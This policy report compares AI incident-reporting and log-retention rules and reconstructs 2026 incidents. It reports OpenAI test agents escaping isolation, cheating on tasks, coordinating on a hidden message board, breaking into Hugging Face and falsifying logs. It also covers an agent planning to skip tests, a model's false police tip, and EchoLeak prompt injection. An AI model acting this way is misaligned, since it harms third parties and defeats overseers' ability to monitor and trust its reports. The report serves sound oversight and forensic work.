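SB 53 does not require developers to keep incident logs. Its only retention duty concerns documents that a developer must publish, such as its safety framework. If the developer redacts part of one, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York also has a five-year rule for redacted material. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, which must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. The developer must keep the unredacted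 audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. An auditor might well discover that incident logs are missing, but the duty to keep the audit report does not cover the logs themselves.

A company could therefore report an incident in California and delete the transcript the next day without breaking any retention rule in SB 53. It might have other legal reasons to keep the transcript, particularly if it expected a lawsuit.

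SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. New York's fines also apply to large developers and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union's two sets of duties

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from "high-risk" systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one in most respects and does not require 50 victims. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU legal obligations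 that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. But the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses and would not normally include a model deceiving its developer without hurting anyone.

Article 55 of the Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. The developer must then send updates until the incident is resolved, followed by a final report. It must keep the relevant documentation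 for at least five years.

The follow-up reports are an important difference from California. A developer can send what it knows in the first few days, but it must explain the cause later, so it has a reason to preserve its evidence until the final report is done.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not apply yet.

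Keeping logs for six months may be too short for some kinds of harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite the argument that certain harms look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. If a hiring system turned down an applicant in January, its log could be gone by August, before anyone had enough cases to notice a pattern of discrimination. These rules also would not preserve the transcripts of an unreleased research model in training, because they cover high-risk systems in use.

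Suppose a company loses control of a model, one person dies as a result, and the company learns this at noon on 1 March. If every deadline runs from that moment, the reports to New York and Illinois are due at noon on 4 March, the report under the EU Code on 11 March, and the California report on 16 March. The company would send the least detailed reports first, which suits an ongoing investigation, but it would need to prepare at least two different accounts of the same event.

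### The White House demand and the voluntary federal practices

In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, but it named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary and also carries no penalties. Its ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

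The practices cover control incidents and near misses, neither of which has to involve an injury, so they cover a much wider range of events than the state laws do. An action can count as a control incident during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies give examples unrelated to hacking, such as unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical machinery.

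If an agent moved $50,000 out of its operator's bank account without instructions, the transfer could easily be a control incident. California would require the developer to report it only if it injured someone, was part of a billion-dollar harm or met the test for dangerous deception. Most control incidents will probably not be reportable, because injuries and billion-dollar losses are rare. Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable is less clear and depends on the facts of that case.

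The practices' reporting stage has three steps: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. SB 53 does not require the first step, so a developer could comply with its reporting duty without notifying a company whose systems its agents had broken into.

Some of the earlier practices would help a developer classify an event. The agencies recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope of a task and any restrictions, setting criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and opening a channel through which outsiders can report problems. A separate practice covers collecting and retaining evidence. But the definition of a control incident includes breaches of "implicit" policies, which may not be written down. The agencies also list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could follow the practices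 and still rate the same event differently.

These practices could in principle become binding through state law. SB 53 lets California designate a federal guidance document as an alternative way to comply if the document is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this route and then failed to follow the guidance would violate SB 53. California would first have to find that the practices meet these conditions, which may be difficult because the document's main definition covers a different kind of event.

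Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute found the details of how the agreement works unclear. A government would not necessarily learn anything from these exchanges.

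### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Reporting clock | Required data items | Recipient | Record-retention duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour disclosure | Five years for material redacted from published documents |
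| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same four items | DIGIT; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour disclosure | Five years for redacted material |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2027 or 2028) | Much the same four categories | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same four items | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Audit reports, for the model's deployment plus five years |
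| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm; then updates and a final report | Initial facts and likely cause, then root cause | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Five years for incident documentation |
| EU, high-risk systems (Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73; postponed) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident details under a separate Commission template | National market surveillance authorities | Six months for automatic logs |
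| US federal key practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | Set by the company's own response plan | No statutory form | Affected parties, government and the public | No legal duty; one practice covers evidence |

### What longer forms ask for

Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's approach with proposals from the OECD and from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Under all three frameworks, developers should report when the incident happened, what system was involved, what caused it and whom it harmed. The frameworks differ in how much detail developers should give and how early they should give it.

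The Commission asks for a start date, an end date and a detection date, but does not formally define them. The "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and those dates could be months apart. The frameworks also do not make clear whether a month and year are enough when nobody knows the exact day.

The Commission asks for details that identify the system, such as its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. A developer should be able to look these up. CSET would also like technical documents such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. The OECD focuses more on how people were using the system, how autonomously it operated, and whether other systems were involved.

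The frameworks differ most in what they ask about causes. The Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and asks for the definitive root cause only in the final report. The OECD and CSET ask for more analysis from the start. The OECD form distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and offers categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance on the system. Detailed categories make reports easier to compare, but a company that has to choose one after three days may be guessing. If the question is open, the company can answer it with a vague paragraph.

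Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template to address some of these problems. Reporters mark each date, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Initial, follow-up and final reports share an identification number, so officials can see how the account changed. Reporters describe what the system did without explaining why, and list suspected causes in a separate section.

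Letting companies mark an answer as unknown is especially useful for studying what records they keep. If many companies gave an exact incident date but marked the detection date as unknown, a regulator would learn that they were not recording detection properly. It could not learn this from blank boxes. Companies could still overuse "unknown" to save work, so the regulator would need to follow up on some of these answers.

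The template is less suitable for incidents in training. It has a field for the release date, which an unreleased model does not have. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition, hiring and medical diagnosis but not model training or evaluation, so a developer would have to tick "other". This is understandable, because the paper discusses monitoring AI systems after deployment, but a regulator could not adopt the form unchanged for the kind of event that the federal practices describe.

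### Facts that a log can hold, and judgements that it can't

The items on these forms range from simple facts to difficult judgements. Even for the simple facts, developers often have to decide which record to use.

| Data item | Records that could help | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident | Timestamped commands and network connections | Which action counts as the beginning |
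| Model version | Settings for the training run or deployed system | Which model to name, if several contributed |
| Detection date | Alert, support ticket or email | Which signal amounted to detection |
| Internal use | Account and project records | Whether training and testing count as "internal use" |
| People affected | Account records, complaints, victims' logs | What counts as being affected |
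| Root cause | Transcript, configuration changes, approvals | Which factor made the difference |
| Deception | Transcript, including written reasoning if kept | Whether the model misled its developer or made a mistake |
| Increased catastrophic risk | Test results and transcripts | What could have happened, and how likely it was |

The model version is among the most factual items on these forms. The detection date is less certain, because the first signal may come from outside the monitoring system. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That analysis concerned failures in commercial services, so the share could be quite different for agents in training. But it suggests that a company searching only its alert logs could give the wrong date if someone had reported the problem earlier by email.

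SB 53 does not define "internal use." An employee who uses an unreleased model to write software is clearly using it internally. It is less clear whether a model is in internal use when it is one of a thousand copies attempting practice tasks in a training run. Two companies with identical records could therefore answer differently when asked whether they had used a model internally, and a state that added up the answers would not know which activities it had counted.

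Identifying an incident's root cause takes more than a complete log. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox through a software flaw after someone gives it a badly worded instruction, and a monitor misses the escape. The records may establish all three facts, but they can't settle whether the company should list the cause as the model, the software or the staff, because the escape might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Sidhu and colleagues' template allows several contributing factors, so the company doesn't have to pick just one, but it must still judge which to include.

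The deception category in the state laws is the hardest case. A developer has to conclude that the model used deceptive techniques, that it used them against the developer, and that it did so to subvert controls or monitoring. The developer must also establish that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and find a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an agent in training deletes the record of a command and then reports that it followed the rules, a developer with a separate copy of the command log can prove that the report conflicts with the log. The agent's written reasoning, if the developer kept it, may show whether the deletion was part of a plan to avoid detection, although written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acted. The run's settings will show which test was under way, but the developer may need the test's design documents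 to establish whether the test was meant to provoke deception.

The company cannot tell from the log whether the deletion demonstrated an increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. One reviewer might see a trivial attempt to get a better score, while another might argue that a model that hides small violations could hide a large one. SB 53 does not specify how big an increase is "material" or what to compare it with, so the reviewers could agree on every fact in the log and still disagree about whether to file a report.

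If the company decides that the increase in risk was not material, it does not have to report the incident, and the state may never learn the facts. SB 53 also does not require the company to record how it reached that decision.

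## What logs developers keep of AI behaviour, and for how long

To judge whether an incident is reportable, a developer first has to find out what its model did. The evidence is spread across several kinds of record, from the text the model read to the notes staff made afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have published how long they keep customers' traffic, usually 30 days by default. Much less is public about the records they keep of their own training and evaluation runs, which were the source of the attack on Hugging Face.

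Suppose an AI company uses its own agent to pay bills. An employee gives the agent a supplier's invoice for $5,000, and the agent pays $50,000. Each kind of record would help explain a different part of the mistake.

### The text the model read and wrote

The model's inputs include the employee's request, the invoice and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Its outputs include any written reasoning and the final answer. If the company kept all of this, it could check whether the invoice had a misprint or contained planted instructions.

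Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The chips' working memory comes first, because the system may overwrite it before finishing a request. Recovering it is "largely aspirational" with current tools, so a regulator would be unwise to ask for it. The full input comes second. It normally disappears when the request ends, and the company usually can't recover it unless it saved it at the time. The model's weights and training data come last because they are the most stable.

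Written reasoning can help explain an action. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite an evaluation in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. They also point out that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating may teach it to hide its bad behaviour. If the payment agent wrote that the invoice was for $50,000, the company would have a useful lead but would still need to check the invoice.

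The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR show that OpenAI had stored at least some of the text from its own evaluations. They don't show whether it stores the same kind of text for every run.

### Tool calls and the software that runs the agent

To move money, a model writes a tool call, a structured request that in this case gives the amount and the account to pay. A separate program, usually called the harness or scaffolding, carries out the request and passes the result back to the model.

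The tool-call record would contain the $50,000 figure, the time and the bank's reply. It may be less complete when the agent uses a tool to start another program, because that program can do hundreds of things while the record contains only the command that started it. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues note that screenshots of an agent's browser may not show that the user or agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

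Records of refused requests matter too. If the agent first tried to pay $500,000 and the harness blocked it, the attempt might count as a near miss, but the bank would have no record of it. Federal evidence practice therefore covers rejected actions and tool calls, according to the National Law Review.

The harness handles everything that goes into the model and every tool call that comes out, so Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, recommends building the main record there. Darinor argues that investigators often cannot tell from ordinary logs what information the model had, why it chose a particular tool, or whose authority it acted under. To establish authority, Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* suggests recording each permission decision along with the version of the policy in force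 and any human approval. The payment company could then tell whether nobody had set a spending limit or the limit had failed.

Harness logs miss anything that happens outside the harness. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. If an agent did either, the harness log could omit the most important part of the incident, even if it recorded everything that happened inside the harness.

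Outsiders seldom learn what these logs contain. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. Ezell and colleagues concluded that the assistant's scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input and the harmful output, but the public notices didn't contain enough detail to establish how or why. Microsoft fixed the flaw and may well have had the logs, but nobody outside the company could use them to check whether the fix was adequate.

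### Host logs, network logs and accounts

A host log records activity on a computer, such as which programs ran and which files they changed, while a network log records connections between computers. These logs can show what happened after a tool call started another program, without relying on the model's description of its own actions.

Network logs are much better at revealing unusual connections than unusual decisions by an agent. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents in July, its monitoring picked up unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, and staff contained the incident within an hour, Infosecurity Magazine reports. But if an agent overpaid an invoice, the network log would have only an ordinary connection to the company's bank at an ordinary time of day. Participants in NIST's May workshop said conventional monitoring may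 miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov. They wanted developers to collect data on the model's reasoning as well.

As a security measure, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, which means giving an agent a fresh computing environment for a task and discarding it afterwards. This makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for the next one, but it also destroys the environment's host logs unless the developer copies them out first.

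The agencies' monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host and network. The co-founder of a security company objects in TechRadar that this list omits identity records, such as which account or access token an agent used. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection seems right. In the invoice example, the bank's log would show which account authorised the payment, and it would be written without the agent's involvement.

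Developers have published very little about how long they keep host and network logs from training runs. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack gives dates for network activity and stolen access rights, which suggests that OpenAI had such logs for parts of June and July, but the account doesn't include a retention policy.

### Alerts and what lies behind them

A monitoring alert records that software flagged some activity, and usually the time. It may include a score or a short description, but it often leaves out the activity itself, which is stored in another log with its own deletion date.

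SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* gives an invented example of this problem. At 03:14, an automated system cuts off part of a company's network because a model has classified the traffic as suspicious. Six hours later, reviewers can tell what the system did and when, but not why, because the raw traffic records have expired and nobody kept the model's score.

Alerts also cover only what the monitors can detect. To improve detection, the October practices recommend placing "canaries" where an agent should never go, which set off an alert if it does. They also recommend a shutdown policy for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It would be sensible to log the failures too, because without a record of when the monitor was working, a week with no alerts could mean that nothing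 happened or that the monitor was off.

OpenAI evidently keeps the times of some alerts, because it has published several. It has not published all its alerts, so outsiders can't tell how many it dismissed or whether it kept the evidence behind those.

### Versions, settings and staff notes

To explain the overpayment, the company also needs to know exactly which system made it. The model's name isn't enough, because changes to the system prompt, the harness or the settings that control randomness can alter an agent's behaviour while the name stays the same.

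Two incidents from 2025 show why a history of changes is useful. In May, xAI's Grok chatbot began raising alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt. A dated copy of each prompt would make that kind of cause fairly easy to find. In April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem in combination. A change log could list all the changes, but someone would still have to test how they interacted.

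A model's weights keep changing during training, so an agent that misbehaves on Monday may have different weights by Tuesday. Investigators therefore need a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved around the time of the incident. The federal practices recommend preserving weights and intermediate checkpoints to the extent that an investigation needs them.

Model checkpoints take up much more storage than text transcripts. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, enough space for a million transcripts of 2 megabytes each. These sizes are illustrative, and screenshots or copied files would make the transcripts bigger, but the comparison suggests that a developer could reasonably keep far more transcripts than checkpoints.

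Even the right checkpoint may not behave the same way twice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also worry that outsiders may be unable to confirm that they have the right one. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the model, settings and other data that produced it. There is no established way to do this yet, so a regulator would usually have to rely on the developer to say which version it was examining.

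The last kind of record comes from staff. An incident ticket can show who opened an alert, what they thought had happened and whom they told. Machine logs can't supply this information, which in New York may determine when the 72-hour reporting period began. Tickets are also the easiest records to leave incomplete, because people settle things in meetings or close an alert with one word.

The federal practices would create more of this paperwork, because they recommend an after-action report and a written decision on restarting the agent, including the risk the company has accepted. OpenAI's chronology includes advice that on-call staff gave on 27 June, but readers cannot tell whether it came from a ticket, a chat message or somebody's memory.

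### How long customers' records last

Darinor reports that OpenAI's published default is to keep logs for 30 days on its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic had the same default, but kept logs for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and for other periods where the law required it. Companies revise these terms, so the Anthropic figures may have changed.

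Both companies also offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store inputs and outputs by default, although the law may still require it to. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may rule out a thorough investigation, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could partly compensate by reducing misuse. Such rules could plausibly reduce misuse, since the developer can turn away suspicious customers, but they do little when a well-meaning customer's agent goes wrong.

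A 30-day default is shorter than the time companies have taken to deal with some incidents. In the earlier example, an analyst opened an alert 63 days late, and a transcript from the day of the alert would have expired more than a month before then. The longer retention period for flagged content would solve this if an automatic alert triggered it, but not if a person had to confirm the violation first.

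Real delays have been longer, and in three cases an ordinary 30-day log would have expired. The false police tip from Anthropic's model went undetected for 72 days. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the agency responsible heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar. The customer retention periods don't necessarily apply to these cases, and OpenAI may have known about the Australian access for some time before it told anyone.

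Keeping flagged content for longer also biases the archive, because the company has better records of what its monitors caught than of what they missed. Ezell and colleagues propose reducing this bias by keeping logs for longer wherever an incident is more likely or could be more severe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Their examples are agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from users' accounts, so the bill-paying agent's logs would be kept for longer from its first day.

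The customer may have records that the developer lacks. A business that builds an agent on another company's model often runs the harness itself, so it can store the inputs and tool calls under its own rules. If the business has a zero-retention contract with the developer, it may hold the only copy.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how the evidence can be divided. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, tool calls and policy checks. The company that supplied the model has its weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The regulator has the harmful outputs and whatever the others choose to provide, and then learns that the supplier has already updated the model. The firm can reconstruct much of what happened, but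 only the supplier can explain it with much confidence. A law requiring reports only from developers would miss part of the evidence.

### The company's own use, training and evaluation

The published retention periods cover customers' data, so they don't show how long a developer keeps records of its own agents. A developer has more freedom with those records because it controls the model, the harness and usually the computers. It could keep everything for years, or delete a run's logs as soon as it has scored the run.

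OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack are the best-known example, but they are limited evidence of how long logs are routinely kept. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents a week after it ended, and from then on had an obvious reason to save everything. The transcripts that METR read in August therefore show that ordinary storage lasted at least about a week. They don't show whether the records would have survived until September if nobody had noticed the attack.

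The 72-day delay at Anthropic is a little more informative, because some trace of the false tip must have lasted that long. But that trace could have been a copy held by the police or a single line in a log, so the public can't infer that Anthropic kept the full transcript.

Employees' everyday use of a company's models seems to be the least visible. An agent that writes code or pays invoices for staff may leave records in the systems that serve customers, in the training systems, or in neither. State incident forms include a question about whether an event involved internal use of a model, but the public has almost no information about how long after an event a developer could answer it.

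The October practices focus on the riskiest of these settings. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said they were aimed particularly at agents that are not yet on the market and have reduced safeguards. By Ezell and colleagues' reasoning, logs of those agents should have some of the longest retention periods. Developers could show that they keep the logs that long by publishing a retention period for training and evaluation logs, as they already do for customers' data.

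### What investigators want developers to keep

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a developer should include in an incident report and what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with timestamps and identifiers |
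| The system | Exact version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation details, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Name, version and what the tool lets an agent do | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

This division would keep the form short but still require the developer to keep the evidence behind it. None of the three state laws has an equivalent of the right-hand column for incident logs.

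The federal practice on collecting and retaining evidence covers many of the same points. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers should retain tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's path, tool calls and reasoning. After an incident, they should also preserve the environments in which the agents ran, along with the sandbox and network logs, and then look for similar agents that took part or had the same control failure. This search requires logs from agents that nobody suspected at the time, so a developer can't do it if it saves evidence only from the agent it caught.

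Whether developers should keep complete logs by default is open to dispute. The US government set a similar requirement for its own cybersecurity logs, then relaxed it. After the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers got into federal networks through widely used software, several agencies lacked the logs they needed. A 2021 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to keep priority logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper "cold" storage for 18 months. In May 2026, OMB replaced it with a baseline of six months of searchable data and 12 months of retrievable data, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

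Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports OMB's explanation that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. This is a reason for caution about asking AI developers to keep everything, but it applies less strongly to transcripts, which are obviously useful in an investigation, than to a large network's routine traffic records.

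The new baseline binds only federal agencies and covers security logs rather than customers' private conversations, so it can't serve as a standard for chatbots without changes. It is still a useful point of comparison for training and evaluation. Logs kept searchable for six months would have outlasted all three delays at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

More specific guidance may take a while. Mondaq reports that NIST's general guide to managing logs, Special Publication 800-92, has not been meaningfully updated in two decades. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, names monitoring and evidence collection as areas for further work ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). This work could lead to a revision of the logging guide, or to separate material on events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence.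 MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. NIST (2026) had already noted repeated calls for guidance in a March report on monitoring deployed AI systems.

### Why a stored log may still fail

In August 2026 CISA published a guide to help federal agencies apply the new baseline. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) notes that a log can be useless if it arrives too late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps, or contains summaries that don't withstand investigation. Any of these problems could affect an AI developer's incident report.

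Missing details are a particular problem when many agents share an account. Suppose 200 copies of the payment agent log in to the bank with the same password. The bank's record will show that the account sent $50,000, but not which copy was responsible, so the company would have to match the payment against 200 transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving every agent its own identity and a named owner, and recording which passwords and tokens it can use. These measures become more important in an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which involved roughly 700 agents.

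An unreliable timestamp can change how a developer classifies an incident. Suppose the bank records the overpayment at 10:01, and the harness records the agent opening an email with planted instructions at 10:04. The agent seems to have overpaid before reading the instructions, so the payment looks uninstructed and could be a control incident. But if the harness's clock was five minutes fast, the agent opened the email at 9:59. The planted instructions may have caused the payment, which would put the incident outside the federal definition.

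Summaries save space by discarding details that seem unimportant at the time. For example, "Agent paid supplier" is an accurate summary of the $50,000 payment, but it leaves out details such as the amount. CISA warns against processing logs as they arrive and keeping only the processed version, because nobody can then go back to the original logs to answer a new question. The guide also treats summaries written by AI as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. Developers will probably rely on such summaries because long transcripts take people a long time to read. The federal practices recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

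A complete and accurate log can also be too slow to search. CISA's guide distinguishes between data that must be searchable immediately, data that can sit in cheaper storage, and evidence that nobody should be able to change. A transcript that takes a week to retrieve is of little use to a developer who must file a report within 72 hours, though it could still help a later investigation.

Agents in tests have altered their own logs, so developers need records that the agents can't reach. Some of these already exist outside the company. A TechRadar article advises potential victims to keep the logs of the systems that agents act on, and to treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim. In the invoice example, the bank's statement would establish how much the agent had paid, even if the company's own log differed. A developer may have more trouble getting such records when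 its agent has broken into a stranger's computer, because the stranger has to notice the intrusion, keep the logs and agree to share them.

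## What the incidents of 2026 show about finding and reconstructing events

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic could usually work out what their agents had done because they had kept transcripts and other logs, but they often didn't look for weeks or months. In the best-documented case, Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems about a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

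### How Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July attack

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and shared what they learned on an improvised message board.

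Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had reached the internet broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests, according to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

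Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, flagged the break-in after connecting several signals. The company cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

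Hugging Face first tried models from commercial AI services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to a model that it could run on its own computers. METR had similar trouble with filters when it investigated the attack at OpenAI, until OpenAI gave it access without them.

Hugging Face was also lucky to have such a detailed log. Its later timeline, which Schneier on Security quotes, reconstructs the actions from the agents' own logs, which were left on a sandbox they had used. Other victims can't count on intruders leaving such logs.

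Even with the log, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. It wrote in its notice that it did not know which model was involved and that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, but these actions had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The alert eventually led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack, which had ended six days before the alert.

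On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's site. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored the files in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, and neither could have identified it as quickly without the other's records. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

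OpenAI later published a timeline of about 70 events, each timed to the minute. The earliest is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to an internal software store. OpenAI preserved the store's contents on 5 July, after finding that someone had taken control of it, so some trace of the April event had probably lasted for 76 days. The report also describes the reasoning of an agent in a training run on 8 May. If nobody set that transcript aside earlier, OpenAI had kept it for more than ten weeks by the time it connected its agents with the break-in. This suggests that OpenAI keeps at least some training transcripts for longer than 30 days, its default for customers' logs.

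Staff had more trouble with a simpler record, that of which models were still in use. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work that used either the research model behind most of the attack or that model's close relatives. They had missed another version from the same family, which they shut down on 29 July.

### What METR recovered, and what it couldn't establish

METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them a copy of the part of the software store the agents used as their main message board. The copy held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with a prefix the agents used to mark their messages. Many of these were fragments of larger files. Reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents, including the 700 or so that joined the attack.

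For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen with a simple search for the message board's location, some of which it had already supplied. A search for known signs of an attack tends to find the agents that investigators already suspect, so the second method was better for identifying other agents that had taken part.

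To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so METR believes it had only a little over 90% of that activity. Some gaps arose when the agents' computing environments reset and wiped the latest part of the transcript. An unknown share of the transcripts also seem to have ended early.

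The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not feasibly reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Judging by its published timeline, OpenAI can establish a few dozen exact times when it needs them, and an incident form would need only a handful.

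METR couldn't rule out that agents had tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. METR thinks tampering is unlikely, because it saw no successful attempt to delete a message.

The two reports also seem to disagree about the transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave METR. A regulator requesting a transcript would therefore need to know which version it was getting.

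METR couldn't establish why many agents had stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It also couldn't question the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI and METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The AI agents that did much of METR's reading made mistakes. While preparing a draft chart, one left out a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that the change was malicious. Developers will probably use similar tools to prepare incident reports, so the reports could contain similar errors even if the logs are good.

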